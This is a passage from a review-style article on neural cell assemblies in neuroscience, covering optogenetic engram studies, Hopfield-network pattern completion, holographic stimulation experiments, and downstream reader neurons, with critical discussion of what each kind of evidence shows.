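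A pattern that existed before a session can still be a functional unit. An assembly that a monkey formed six weeks ago might be active in sleep both before and after today's session, and it would then contribute little to explained variance. The measure tests whether recent experience changed the correlations, not whether the neurons perform a function together.

Researchers have to intervene to answer that second question. *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* cites experiments in which disrupting ripples impaired later recall. This suggests that something in the ripples matters for memory, but interrupting a ripple stops the activity of many neurons at once.

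### Labeling neurons and driving them with light

Forced reactivation can be more selective. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, labeled neurons according to their activity. An engram is the lasting physical trace of a memory, and researchers often call the neurons that carry it engram cells.

The method uses a gene called *c-fos*, which switches on in neurons that have recently been very active. In the team's genetically modified mice, the switch that controls *c-fos* also made the cell produce a protein called tTA. A virus had delivered a second gene, which tTA can turn on, for a light-sensitive channel called channelrhodopsin-2. The drug doxycycline stops tTA from turning on this gene, so no new cells were labeled while the mice received the drug. When the team withdrew it, neurons that became active started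 to make the channel, and blue light from an implanted optical fiber could later make them fire.

The team labeled cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where only 2–4% of the main cells are active in any one environment. They withdrew the drug for two days, shocked the mice in one chamber, and then restored the drug. Over the next five days, they tested the mice in a different chamber, where the mice had previously shown little fear. The mice froze about 15% of the time when the light was on, and significantly less when it was off. Freezing rose to about 25% when the team withdrew the drug for only one day, which reduced the labeling of unrelated cells, and to about 35% when the team labeled and stimulated both sides of the brain. Mice typically freeze about 60% of the time when returned to the chamber where they were shocked.

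The controls make a strong case that it matters which cells the light drives:

- Mice that went through the same procedure without shocks had a similar share of labeled cells, but light did not make them freeze.
- Mice whose labeled cells lacked the light-sensitive channel did not freeze more either.
- Some mice received shocks in one chamber but had cells labeled in another. Light had no significant effect on them, and in separate mice the cells active in the two chambers overlapped only as much as chance predicts.

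Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, then used the method to form an association. They labeled cells that were active while mice explored a harmless chamber, then reactivated those cells while the mice received shocks elsewhere. The mice later froze more in the harmless chamber.

But the effect of driven cells can depend on other neural activity. *Catching the engram* describes a 2012 experiment by Garner and colleagues, who labeled neurons in one environment and activated them with a drug while mice received shocks in a second. The mice later froze only when they were in the second environment and the drug was active, which suggests that they had learned to associate the shocks with the combination of the drug-driven activity and the normal response to the second environment.

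Roy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, extended the method to a dozen brain regions. Light caused freezing in nine of them, including seven where nobody had shown this before, but not in the primary visual cortex or the whisker area of the touch cortex. In the newly identified regions, driving randomly labeled cells had no effect. Cells in CA1 evoked freezing at 4 pulses per second but not at 20, which is a reason to ask what activity the light actually produces.

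### What happens in the network during stimulation?

Liu and colleagues recorded only ten labeled neurons responding to light, all in anesthetized mice. Their evidence that the memory had returned was that awake mice froze. But the light may have produced an artificial pattern close enough to the original to cause the same behavior.

Coelho, Mocle and colleagues (2024), in *Dentate gyrus ensembles gate context-dependent neural states and memory retrieval*, looked for the original pattern in an area they did not stimulate. They first labeled dentate gyrus cells that were active while mice were in one of two boxes, one black and one white, this time with a receptor that lets a drug excite the cells. They then trained the mice to dig for sugar in one of two scented wells. The sugar was under one scent in the black box and under the other in the white box.

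In an unfamiliar box, mice dug equally in both wells without the drug, but with it they preferred the scent that had been correct in the labeled box. In the other training box, the drug reversed their choice. In a separate experiment, silencing the labeled cells removed the mice's preference in the labeled box, so the cells were necessary as well as sufficient to influence the choice.

The team also used miniature microscopes to image about 200 to 280 CA1 neurons at a time in six mice. They identified groups of co-active neurons in each box on the last day of training and measured how often those groups became active in the tests. Driving the dentate gyrus cells increased the share of activations that belonged to groups from the labeled box. This is better evidence than behavior alone that a pattern returned, because the drug did not directly excite the CA1 neurons.

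The effect was limited to brief events. Neither the average activity of the CA1 population nor its overall pattern of pairwise correlations became more like that of the labeled box. The team also used a lenient criterion for a group, accepting any principal component whose eigenvalue was more than one standard deviation above the average in circularly shifted data. Some of the "ensembles" may therefore have been weak or mixed, but that would not easily explain why driving the cells favored groups from one box over groups from the other.

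Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025), in *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, recorded from CA1 while using light to drive labeled cells there. They compared two predictions. If the light controls the labeled cells and does not affect the others, the labeled cells should follow its pulses and lose their normal relationship to the animal's position. If the network compensates, both labeled and unlabeled cells should change somewhat, but the relationships between cells should stay much the same.

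The results depended on what the mouse was doing. When the team held the mice's heads still, 67% of labeled cells increased their firing, compared with 32% of unlabeled ones. When the mice ran around a circular track for food, 22% of labeled cells and 19% of unlabeled ones did, which was not a significant difference. The place cells kept their preferred spots during the light stimulation. Pairs of cells that fired together more strongly before the light also tended to do so during it, with a correlation of 0.48, or 0.54 for pairs in which both cells were labeled.

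The light still evoked a memory in another experiment. Mice learned to avoid the part of an arena where they received shocks, and the team labeled cells active during this task. Two weeks later, in a similar arena where the mice had never received a shock, light made them avoid the corresponding area. Mice without the light-sensitive channel did not avoid it, and neither did mice whose cells were labeled in the harmless arena. Jou and colleagues conclude that stimulation leads the network to express patterns it already has, instead of imposing the pattern of the light pulses.

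The recordings only partly support that conclusion. A correlation of 0.48 means that the earlier relationships account for about 23% of the variation in the later ones. Much of the pattern therefore changed, although some of that change could be noise or ordinary drift. The proposed mechanism is also uncertain. In a network that compensates, the driven cells should excite inhibitory neurons, which then restrain the other cells. But only 2 of 44 presumed inhibitory neurons increased their firing.

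The recordings also make it hard to tell whether the light brought back the original assembly or the network simply carried on as before. The running mice received the light on the same track where the team had labeled their cells, so the patterns already active there were the ones the labeled cells belonged to. The mice that showed light-evoked avoidance were in a different arena from where the team had labeled their cells, but the team did not record their neurons.

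### From evoked behavior to a reactivated assembly

These findings weaken the common inference that, when light causes freezing, the labeled cells are the assembly and the light has reactivated it. The controls in the behavioral experiments show that driving those particular cells has a specific effect. But the light may only push the network towards a stored pattern that includes many unlabeled cells and omits some of the labeled ones. In that case, stimulating the labeled cells triggers the assembly, but a cell's being labeled is weak evidence that it belongs to the assembly.

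The labeling method is another reason not to equate the two. A labeled group contains every cell in the target area that was active enough over hours or days, including cells that responded to unrelated events. Newer methods shorten this period. In *Deconstruction of a Memory Engram Reveals Distinct Ensembles Recruited at Learning*, researchers labeled only the CA1 cells that were active while they shone blue light on them, and later used yellow light to activate the labeled cells and trigger recall. This method labels fewer unrelated cells, but pulses of light still tend to make the labeled cells fire at the same time, whatever their original timing.

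The CA1 results of Coelho and colleagues and of Jou and colleagues are compatible. Both teams found that the overall pattern of correlations between pairs of neurons shifted little towards a new one, and Coelho and colleagues found the returning groups only when they searched for brief, specific events. A study that measures only average correlations could miss an assembly that returns for a fraction of a second at a time. But Coelho and colleagues used the drug in their imaging experiment and tested light only for its effect on behavior, so nobody yet knows whether regular light pulses bring back the same CA1 groups. They also did not show that those groups caused the mice to choose a particular well. They suggest testing this by detecting the groups as they become active and interrupting them, to see whether the mice lose their preference.

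## What does completion from a partial cue show?

Pattern completion is the recovery of a whole activity pattern from part of it. To test for it, researchers activate some members of a group and check whether the others become active. As in the earlier example of eight correlated neurons, this can distinguish neurons that excite one another from neurons that only share an input.

### Completion in a Hopfield network

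The standard model of completion is a network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. Every unit has a connection to every other unit and is either active (+1) or inactive (−1). The weights come from a version of Hebb's rule. If *pᵢ* is the state of unit *i* in the stored pattern, the weight between units *i* and *j* is

*wᵢⱼ* = *pᵢpⱼ*

To store one pattern, the network sets the weight between two units to the product of their states in that pattern, which is +1 if the states match and −1 if they differ. Negative weights act as inhibition. If the network stores several patterns, each weight is the sum of these products.

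Recall starts from a cue, and the units update one at a time. The input to unit *i* is the sum of *wᵢⱼsⱼ* over all other units *j*, where *sⱼ* is the current state of unit *j*. Unit *i* becomes active if its input is positive and inactive if its input is negative. Updating continues until no unit changes.

Suppose units 1 to 3 are active in the stored pattern, units 4 to 6 are inactive, and the cue has the wrong state for units 3 and 6.

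| Unit | Stored pattern | Cue | Input from the other five | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | −1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |

Unit 3 receives input from four units in the right state and one in the wrong state, which gives 4 − 1 = 3. Unit 1 receives input from three units in the right state and two in the wrong state, which gives 3 − 2 = 1. All six inputs have the correct sign, so the order of the updates doesn't matter. Units 3 and 6 switch, the others don't change, and the network reaches the stored pattern and stays there.

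A network of this kind always settles, because every switch lowers its energy, defined as minus the sum of *wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ* over all pairs of units. In the example, the energy falls from 1 to −5 and then to −15. But the network can settle into the wrong pattern. A cue with four wrong units would lead it to the exact opposite of the stored pattern, which is just as stable.

Completion here depends entirely on the connections. If all weights were zero, every input would be zero and the cue would never change. An outside source could still switch the six units on and off together, making them perfectly correlated, but setting four of them by hand would not change the other two. MLP neurons in the same layer of a language model are similar, because they receive their input from outside the group and have no connections to one another.

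### How much of the pattern came back?

A cue that contains most of a pattern already resembles it, so a measure of completion has to subtract that resemblance. Kopsick, Kilgore and colleagues (2024), in *Formation and retrieval of cell assemblies*, calculate two correlations. One is between the partial cue and the full cue (*r*cue), and the other is between the network's responses to them (*r*out). Completion is then

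(*r*out − *r*cue) / (1 − *r*cue)

In the six-unit example, *r*cue is 0.33 and *r*out is 1, so completion is 100%. If only unit 3 had switched, *r*out would be 0.71 and completion would be about 56%. Completion of 0% means that the output is no closer to the pattern than the cue was.

Kopsick and colleagues applied the measure to a simulation of mouse CA3, the heavily interconnected part of the hippocampus. The model had 84,053 neurons of eight types and about 176 million connections. During training, the researchers repeatedly activated three groups of 275 excitatory cells, which strengthened the connections within each group but left those between groups about the same. They then activated half of a group, and most of the other half responded within the same 20 ms. Some completion appeared after as few as 15 activations of each group. With more training, completion remained substantial until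 the cue left out about 70% of the group's cells.

A cue with a high completion score may also have activated other assemblies. The team therefore calculated specificity. They subtracted the average number of active cells in the other assemblies from the number in the cued assembly, then divided the result by the number of active cells in the cued assembly. If 200 cells are active in the cued assembly and an average of 50 in the others, specificity is 75%. When the team made the assemblies share more of their cells, completion changed little up to an overlap of 20%, but specificity fell substantially.

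In an animal, the light itself activates the cue cells, so they will resemble the stored pattern even if no completion occurs. Such measures can therefore show completion only in cells that the light did not drive.

### Driving chosen cells in visual cortex

Two-photon holographic optogenetics can activate a chosen part of a group of neurons, whereas light from an optical fiber reaches every labeled cell in an area. The neurons make both a light-sensitive channel and a fluorescent calcium indicator, so researchers can watch the cells and choose targets by how they respond. As Papaioannou and Medini (2022) explain in *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits*, a programmable device then splits a laser beam into many beams and focuses each on a chosen neuron. The channels open mainly at the focal point, where the light is most concentrated.

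Carrillo-Reid and colleagues (2016), in *Imprinting and recalling cortical ensembles*, used the method to create a group by repeatedly activating the same neurons together in the visual cortex of awake mice. Rafael Yuste, one of the researchers, gave the number of neurons as 20 in the Kavli Foundation's *Researchers "Reprogram" Network of Brain Cells with Thin Beam of Light*. Afterwards the neurons became active together spontaneously, even on later days. Stimulating a single cell could also reactivate the group.

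This is close to a direct test of Hebb's idea, because the researchers made the cells fire together before the completion occurred. It does not prove that the connections between those cells grew stronger, since cells that had become more excitable might also respond more readily to existing connections. The team had not yet tested whether the new group affected the mouse's behavior.

Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019) added such a test in *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*. Their mice had learned to lick when they saw a "Go" stimulus. The team used a statistical model of the recorded activity to pick out neurons that seemed likely to trigger the ensemble for that stimulus. Activating two of these neurons could make a mouse lick when there was no stimulus. Recalling the ensemble while the stimulus was present improved the mice's performance,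 and disrupting it worsened it.

The ensembles contained tens of neurons, so two cells are a very small cue. *Identifying properties of pattern completion neurons in a computational model* (Baker and Gong, 2023) reports that the stimulation in the 2019 experiment recalled the ensemble on only about 5% of trials, so averaging over all trials would hide most of the completion. If the mice licked mainly on the trials when the ensemble returned, the light alone would not explain the difference, because it was the same on every trial.

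Baker and Gong used a simulation of 4,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex to explore why completion might fail so often. They identified ensembles of about 40 densely connected excitatory cells, strengthened the connections within one of them, and stimulated 30 different pairs of its members 800 times each. They counted the ensemble as recalled if 75% of its cells fired within 10 ms. The average success rate was again just under 5%. Recall was more likely when the stimulated pair had more connections and when the whole ensemble was already close to its firing threshold. When they stimulated five cells instead of two, ensembles activated reliably.

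So if an experimenter stimulates two badly chosen members and the rest of the group doesn't respond, that is only weak evidence that the group is not an assembly. But Baker and Gong chose groups for their dense connections, so their simulation cannot show how common such groups are in real cortex.

Other teams have chosen target cells by averaging each cell's activity over the relevant trials, and have driven more of them. Carrillo-Reid and Calderon give a range of 10 to 30 cells for these studies. In one, *Cortical layer-specific critical dynamics triggering perception* (Marshel and colleagues, 2019), mice learned to distinguish visual stimuli by their orientation. When the team used light to drive neurons that preferred one orientation, the mice responded as if they had seen it. The activity spread from layer 2/3, near the surface of the cortex, to the deeper layer 5. Driving smaller groups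 of cells in layer 5 was as effective as driving larger groups in layer 2/3. The activity that followed the light resembled the response to real stimuli and predicted what the mouse would do.

These behavioral effects show that the driven cells can influence a decision, but not that they do so by recruiting the rest of an assembly. Ten to thirty cells might affect behavior through their own outputs, so it matters what the undriven cells were doing.

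### Cells that respond to illusory contours

In *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference*, Shin, Ogando and colleagues (2025) based their main test on undriven cells. They used illusory contours, which are edges that people and many animals see where the image contains none. Each image had four white circles containing black segments. In two images, the segments lined up so that a bar seemed to cross the empty space between the circles. The team made two control images by swapping halves between these two, which kept all the segments but removed the illusory bar.

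In layer 2/3 of the primary visual cortex (V1), about 4.3% of neurons responded to one of the two contour images but to neither control image. These contour cells tended to prefer real lines with the same orientation as the illusory bar. Other neurons (segment cells) responded to the black segment in a particular circle, whether or not it formed part of an illusory bar.

The team trained a decoder, a program that learns to identify which of the four images a mouse is viewing from its neurons' activity. They then gave it activity recorded while the mice viewed new images with a real bar. These images overlapped equally with a contour image and a control image, but the decoder more often classified them as the contour image. This tendency disappeared when the researchers set the activity of the contour cells to zero in the decoder's input, even though these cells made up only about 30 of the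 nearly 2,000 recorded neurons. Removing the segment cells did not have this effect. The procedure resembles an ablation, but it changes only the decoder's input, after the contour cells have already affected the rest of the brain.

The completion experiment involved 24 sessions in four mice. In each session, the team showed the images, identified the contour and segment cells within minutes, and then stimulated chosen cells with ten brief pulses of light over one second while showing no image. The researchers targeted an average of 18 contour cells or 22 segment cells at a time. On average, about 14 of the contour targets and 16 of the segment targets were real neurons that responded to the light.

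To test for completion, the researchers trained the decoder only on trials with images, using neurons more than 50 micrometers (µm) from every target, far enough to exclude direct effects of the light. They then used it to classify the activity of those neurons when the light drove the targets. With four possible images, chance is 0.25.

| Cells driven by light | Number of ensembles | Median accuracy from undriven cells | Middle half of the results |
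|---|---|---|---|
| Contour cells | 32 | 0.37 | 0.29–0.58 |
| Segment cells | 37 | 0.23 | 0.17–0.35 |

Decoding accuracy was well above chance when the light drove contour cells, but not when it drove segment cells. Even on real images, the decoder's average accuracy was only 0.48 for trials not used to train it, compared with 0.40 for trials in which the light drove contour cells. The light therefore produced about two-thirds of the above-chance accuracy that the images did.

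The segment cells are a valuable control because the correct answers were the same two contour images. A decoder that randomly classified every light trial as one of those two images would score 0.5 without any information about which ensemble the light had driven. If light alone biased the decoder toward those images, the score for segment cells should have been high too. The team also drove cells selective for one of the control images. These cells were much less effective at evoking the pattern for their own image, even when the team matched the number of cells and their selectivity.

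Driving a few cells suppressed the other neurons on average, as in earlier studies, so the accuracy figures do not mean that activity rose throughout the pattern. But when the driven cells were contour cells, neurons that normally responded to the matching contour image initially became more active than neurons that did not. The researchers standardized each cell's activity across all the light trials, so the decoder used differences between trials rather than the overall level of activity.

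The team used light to drive nearly every contour cell it could see, so almost none remained among the undriven cells. The decoder must have relied on other neurons that take part in the response to a contour image, including segment cells. This is completion in the sense that a small part of the response to an image brought back some of the rest. But it does not show that contour cells recruit one another, so it is not evidence that they form an assembly in Hebb's sense. The equivalent in the six-unit network would be to set all six units correctly and observe a change in units outside the group.

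Shin and colleagues also looked outside V1, using a microscope with a much wider field of view that they had developed for *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*. They concluded that segment cells pass information forward to higher visual areas while contour cells reinforce the pattern within V1. The evidence for this division is weaker. In the higher areas, median accuracy was 0.278 when the light drove segment cells and 0.275 when it drove contour cells, which gives little reason to think that the cells differ. The segment result just passed a test against chance (*p* = 0.046) and the contour result did not (*p* = 0.35), but this may be because there were 22 segment ensembles and only 11 contour ensembles.

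### Suppression in auditory cortex

Driving part of a group can also have the opposite effect. In *Rapid rebalancing of co-tuned ensemble activity in the auditory cortex*, Kang, Babola and Kanold (2025) studied neurons that preferred a tone of either 16 or 54 kHz in awake mice. They chose five strongly responsive cells with the same preference and drove them with light while playing tones. About 72% of the targeted cells responded more strongly than before.

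Cells that preferred the same frequency as the driven cells, but were not driven themselves, responded less. Neurons in auditory cortex adapt to a repeated tone even without stimulation, so the team compared this drop with the change in control sessions with the laser power set to zero. When the light drove 16 kHz cells, the response of other 16 kHz cells to a 16 kHz tone fell significantly more than in the control sessions. The same was true of 54 kHz cells and a 54 kHz tone. Other combinations showed no significant effect. The total activity of the sound-responsive cells did not change significantly either, which is why Kang and colleagues describe the result as a rebalancing.

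The mechanism behind the drop is unclear. The drop was present from the first trial, as expected if the driven cells excited inhibitory neurons that suppressed the others. But it persisted in the next session, when there was no light, so direct inhibition cannot fully explain it. Kang and colleagues suggest that connections changed rapidly, and they acknowledge that a few of the cells they targeted may have been inhibitory. The control sessions also used different patches of cortex, so the comparison is between different sets of cells.

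This result counts against the idea that any neurons with the same preference will recruit one another, but it is weaker evidence against completion in general. The team selected the cells by their preferred tone and did not test whether they formed a candidate assembly. The tone was also playing during the stimulation, so the other cells were already receiving their usual input, which left no missing part of the pattern to restore. In the experiments on completion, the light usually came without a sensory stimulus.

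The same circuit may produce both suppression and completion. In Baker and Gong's simulation, driving a single neuron suppressed cells with a similar preference more than others, but driving two members of a strengthened ensemble sometimes activated most of it. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* reports opposite effects in mouse visual cortex, depending on how many cells with the same preference the light drove. A study that tries only one cue size could therefore miss completion or mistake it for the circuit's general behavior.

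### What a completion experiment has to control for

Stray light can activate neighboring cells directly, which can look like recruitment. Carrillo-Reid and Calderon warn that this can happen up to about 40 µm from a target. Researchers can measure the spread by moving the beam away from a cell in small steps until the cell stops responding, and then exclude every neuron within that distance of a target. Kang and colleagues excluded cells within 20 µm, a smaller margin than the 50 µm that Shin and colleagues used. Stray activation is unlikely to explain Kang and colleagues' result, however, because it should raise a cell's response and they found a drop.

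Even perfectly aimed light may activate cells unrelated to an assembly. In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, researchers drove single neurons in the visual cortex of resting mice while recording 100 to 300 others nearby, and found rapid, widespread excitation. A response in other neurons is therefore not enough to show completion. An experiment also needs to drive an equal number of cells from outside the group, with the same power, and show that they do not bring back the same pattern. Sessions with the laser at zero power cannot replace this comparison, because they control for the passage of time and the repeated stimuli but not for the effects of driving neurons.

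To show that members recruit one another, researchers also have to leave some members unstimulated. If a group has 18 known members, they could stimulate nine and compare the other nine with neurons outside the group that have similar firing rates and lie at similar distances from the targets. Repeating this with different halves would show whether a few well-connected cells account for the effect. They should also check that other assemblies stay quiet, because a cue that activates everything would appear to complete the group without being specific to it.

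The driven contour cells could still recruit other V1 cells indirectly. A signal crosses a single connection between cortical neurons in a few milliseconds, but Shin and colleagues imaged each cell about 7.5 times per second and averaged its activity over a second. That leaves time for activity to travel from V1 to a higher visual area and back. This detour is plausible because earlier studies, which they cite, found that silencing one of those areas weakens V1's response to illusory contours. Researchers could test this by silencing the same area while driving the contour cells. If the undriven V1 cells still showed the pattern, its recovery would not depend on that area.

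## Do downstream neurons respond to an assembly as a whole?

Neurons that do not excite one another can still act as a unit if other neurons respond to their joint activity. In *Neural syntax*, the neuroscientist György Buzsáki (2010) defined an assembly by this response. He used "reader" for a neuron, or any larger mechanism, that turns a group's activity into an output.

### Defining an assembly by its reader

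In the simplest case, the reader is a single neuron that adds up input arriving within a 10 to 30 ms window. If several upstream neurons fire within that window and make the reader fire, they are an assembly for that reader. A spike outside the window can only belong to a different assembly.

Buzsáki offered the reader definition as an alternative to two older approaches. Many researchers show an animal a stimulus and treat the neurons that respond as the assembly that represents it. Buzsáki objected that the features by which we recognize an object are products of the brain, not universal properties of the outside world. A group that matches an experimenter's category may therefore not be a unit in the brain's own processing. Hebb's approach defines an assembly by the strong connections among its members. Buzsáki replied that connections are not enough, because even a densely connected group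 needs to produce some output. Under the reader definition, members don't need direct connections to each other, although such connections would help the same group become active again.

Membership in an assembly then depends on the reader. Suppose one reader fires whenever neurons 1, 5 and 9 fire together, and also whenever neurons 1, 5 and 12 do, so the two combinations are equivalent for that reader. A second reader might respond only to neurons 1, 5 and 9. Neuron 12 would then belong to an assembly for the first reader but not for the second.

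The definition is also easy to satisfy. A cortical neuron usually needs several inputs at once to fire, so any handful of neurons that pushes it over its threshold would qualify as an assembly, even if they never fired together again. To show that assemblies are special, researchers need to find groups that recur and downstream neurons whose responses go beyond the members' separate effects.

### Readers in sleeping rats

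Pompili and colleagues looked for such readers in four rats, with five sessions each. They recorded from the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, an area important for fear, which are connected in both directions. They analyzed sleep because sensory input and movement have little influence on brain activity then. Using PCA-ICA, they found candidate assemblies in both areas. A prefrontal candidate became active about 1.8 times per second on average, and an amygdalar one about 1.5 times.

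For each candidate assembly, the team averaged the activity of each neuron in the other area around the moments when the assembly was active. A neuron counted as a reader if its firing was higher than in shuffled data 10 to 30 ms later, about the time signals take to travel between the two areas.

| Location of the assembly | Location of the reader | Assembly–reader pairs | Readers | Readers that also belonged to an assembly |
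|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal cortex | Amygdala | 347 | 204 | 82 |
| Amygdala | Prefrontal cortex | 502 | 404 | 278 |

The number of significant pairs peaked at a delay of about 20 ms, and the responses were almost identical in two random halves of the data. Many readers belonged to candidate assemblies themselves, so Pompili and colleagues suggest that assemblies can respond to other assemblies.

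### Three tests of a joint effect

A reader neuron might respond to only one or two influential members of an assembly, making the rest irrelevant. Not every member fires each time an assembly becomes active, so the team selected the occasions when the most influential member, or the top two, did not fire. They judged influence by how strongly the reader responded to a member's spikes when the assembly was not active. The readers still fired well above their baseline rate without these members, so the other members matter too. However, a reader that only adds up its inputs would also pass this test.

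The second test compared the response with that sum. The team fitted a regression model to spikes that members fired while the assembly was not active, to estimate how much each member contributes by itself. They then used the model to predict the reader's response during assembly activations, and calculated

*S* = (observed response − predicted response) / predicted response at 20 ms

If the model predicts 0.10 reader spikes at 20 ms and the reader produces 0.15, *S* is 0.5. For a reader that only adds, *S* should stay near zero. In the recordings, *S* peaked about 20 ms after the assembly's activity and was significantly higher than it had been half a second before that activity. The team also simulated two readers. One fired after every member spike and showed no such increase. The real readers closely resembled the other, which normally fired only when at least half the members were active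 together.

The third test compares one spike from each of two members, A and B, with two spikes from A alone. Readers responded more strongly to A and B only if the two spikes were less than about 25 ms apart. The team tested every pair with the roles of A and B swapped as well, so differences in their influence should cancel out on average.

The last two tests help to narrow down what kind of reader these neurons are. If all members have the same influence, four simple kinds of reader would behave as follows:

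| The reader's rule | Response exceeds the sum? | A and B stronger than A twice? | A and B different from A and C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up all spikes | No | No | No |
| Fire when enough spikes arrive | Yes | No | No |
| Fire when enough different members are active | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fire for particular combinations, such as A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The results fit the last two rules. Pompili and colleagues conclude that the response depends on which neurons are active and not just on their total drive. But their third test shows only that two different members have more effect than one member firing twice, not that A and B have more effect than A and C.

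Both results also have other possible explanations. Electrodes detect only a small share of the neurons in an area, and when the recorded members of an assembly fire together, unrecorded neurons probably fire too. A reader that only adds up its inputs would then receive more input than the regression model accounts for. The simulated readers cannot rule this out, because they responded only to recorded members. The same problem affects the third test, since A and B firing together is probably a better sign of a large burst of activity than A firing twice. A connection can also weaken briefly after a spike, which would reduce the effect of A's second spike.

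### Incomplete and overlapping assemblies

Pompili and colleagues also measured how a reader's response changed with the number of active members. They compared a proportional response, in which half the members produce half the full response, with an S-shaped curve:

*F*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*x* − *x*₀)))

Here *x* is the share of members that are active, *x*₀ is the midpoint of the curve and *k* is its steepness. With a midpoint of 0.4 and a steepness of 10, one active member out of four produces about 18% of the full response, two produce 73% and three produce 97%.

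The S-shaped curve fitted the data significantly better than the proportional response did. This is partly expected, because the curve has two adjustable values and the proportional response has none. But the responses were significantly greater than proportional when more than a third of the members were active, and that result doesn't depend on how well the curve fits.

The team calls this pattern completion, but they mean that the reader responds almost as if the silent members had fired, whereas experimenters using light look for the silent members to actually start firing. An assembly could therefore have this property even if its members were not connected to one another. The absence of one member may also make little difference to the reader, even if that member contributes when fewer of the others are active.

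Readers also distinguished between assemblies, which the team calls pattern separation. A reader typically responded to only a few of the assemblies recorded at the same time. In a stricter test, the team compared a reader's response to its own assembly (*r*₁) with its response to another assembly that shared at least a quarter of its members (*r*₂). Their index, (*r*₁ − *r*₂)/(*r*₁ + *r*₂), was significantly higher than when they shuffled which assembly had been active.

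If a reader responds to A, B, C and D but much less to A, B and E, then E cannot fully replace C and D. This is better evidence that membership matters than comparing the response to A and B with the response to A firing twice. But it is not evidence of a joint effect, because a reader that adds up its inputs would respond the same way if it had strong connections from C and D and a weak one from E.

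### Changes after fear learning

If readers are important for behavior, learning should change which assemblies they respond to. Pompili and colleagues tested this by giving the rats foot shocks paired with a sound in one chamber. In later extinction sessions, they returned the rats to that chamber but played no sound and gave no shocks. They compared sleep before and after each kind of session and used sessions before any training as controls.

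More prefrontal readers changed their responses to amygdalar assemblies after fear conditioning than after control sessions (*p* = 0.0017). Some began to respond to an assembly and others stopped, although many of the assemblies were active both before and after conditioning. Extinction had no significant effect on these responses, but it did change the responses of amygdalar readers to prefrontal assemblies (*p* = 0.035), which conditioning did not. The team had predicted this pattern because earlier work suggested that fear signals pass from the amygdala to the prefrontal cortex, and that the prefrontal cortex controls the amygdala during extinction.

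The results suggest that the relationship between an assembly and its reader can change while the assembly stays recognizable. A fixed list of members would not show this change. The evidence that conditioning and extinction have opposite effects is weaker. The extinction result was only just statistically significant, and a significant effect in one condition but not in another does not by itself show that the two conditions differ.

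Current methods cannot manipulate assemblies directly, so Pompili and colleagues treat learning as a substitute. But fear conditioning affects much more than one group of neurons. The 20 ms delay could also come from a third brain area that excites both the assembly and the reader. If learning changed that area's connections, the reader's apparent response to the assembly would change too.

### Driving cells in one area and recording in others

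Stimulating a group of neurons can show that its activity affects other areas. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* reports several such experiments in mouse visual cortex. In the first, the researchers stimulated different sets of 3 to 20 cells in the lateromedial area (LM), a higher visual area. They then trained a decoder to identify which of two patterns they had stimulated, using only the activity of neurons outside LM. The decoder was correct on 65% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

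So driving different groups of cells has different effects elsewhere in the cortex. But any two groups with different outgoing connections could have different effects, whether or not their members normally fire together. As in completion experiments, researchers would need to compare these groups with equally large groups of unrelated cells to find out whether firing together matters.

In the second experiment, the team used light to activate groups of V1 neurons that preferred the same one of four line orientations, without showing the mouse an image. The decoder had been trained only on responses to real striped patterns. Across 11 sessions, it identified the right orientation on 31.6% of trials using all the recorded neurons, including those in V1, and on 27.1% using only the neurons in higher visual areas. Chance was 25%. The downstream effect was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04)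 but very small, so most of what the decoder could detect was in V1 itself.

A third experiment came closer to testing for a joint effect. The team stimulated 35 cells in V1 and 35 in LM, first separately and then together, and compared other neurons' responses to the joint stimulation with the sum of their responses to the separate stimulations. Among 56 cells that LM stimulation affected and for which this sum was positive, 91% responded less than the sum. A few cells that V1 stimulation affected responded much more than the sum. These results came from three sessions in two mice, and the researchers present them as a demonstration of the method, not as firm biological conclusions.

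The smaller-than-expected responses don't contradict the rat results. The mouse experiment combined signals from two areas over about a second, while the rat study concerned members of the same group firing within 25 ms of each other. The microscope also recorded each cell only three to five times per second, too slowly to separate direct responses from indirect ones, and the light probably activated some untargeted neighbors. An experiment closer to the rat study would drive A alone, B alone and both together with single, precisely timed spikes while recording a reader neuron with electrodes.

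The team's connectivity experiments also support separating the reader test from the completion test. Driving a group suppressed the other responsive cells in the same area on average but excited those in distant areas. A group can therefore excite neurons elsewhere even when it does not excite its neighbors.

### Does it matter which members fire?

Evidence from mouse V1 seems to contradict Pompili and colleagues' claim about identity. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) summarizes work on layer 2/3 neurons and their partners, defined for each neuron as the layer 4 cells whose activity correlated significantly with its own. A layer 2/3 neuron rarely fired when few of its partners were active, but became much more likely to fire once about 13% of them were active together. Its response depended on how many partners were active, not on which ones.

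The paper describes a similar result in an artificial network whose neurons produce all-or-nothing spikes. The researchers trained classifiers that used the activity of a neuron's partners in the previous layer to predict whether the neuron would fire. Predictions based on which partners were active were only slightly better than predictions based on how many were active.

These findings conflict less with the rat study than they appear to. A reader that counts active partners would count two when A and B fire but only one when A fires twice, which would produce the stronger response to A and B. It could also distinguish between overlapping assemblies, because neurons that are not its partners would not add to the count. Membership would matter, but the members would be largely interchangeable, much like the alternative routes in Hebb's lattice.

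But the V1 result doesn't prove that partners are interchangeable. The researchers chose partners whose activity correlated with the neuron's, so we should expect it to fire more when more of them are active. Partners that respond to the same images also tend to be active together, so knowing which ones fired would add little to a prediction of the neuron's activity, even if some had much stronger effects than others. Stimulating five partners, and then five different ones, would directly test whether they are interchangeable.

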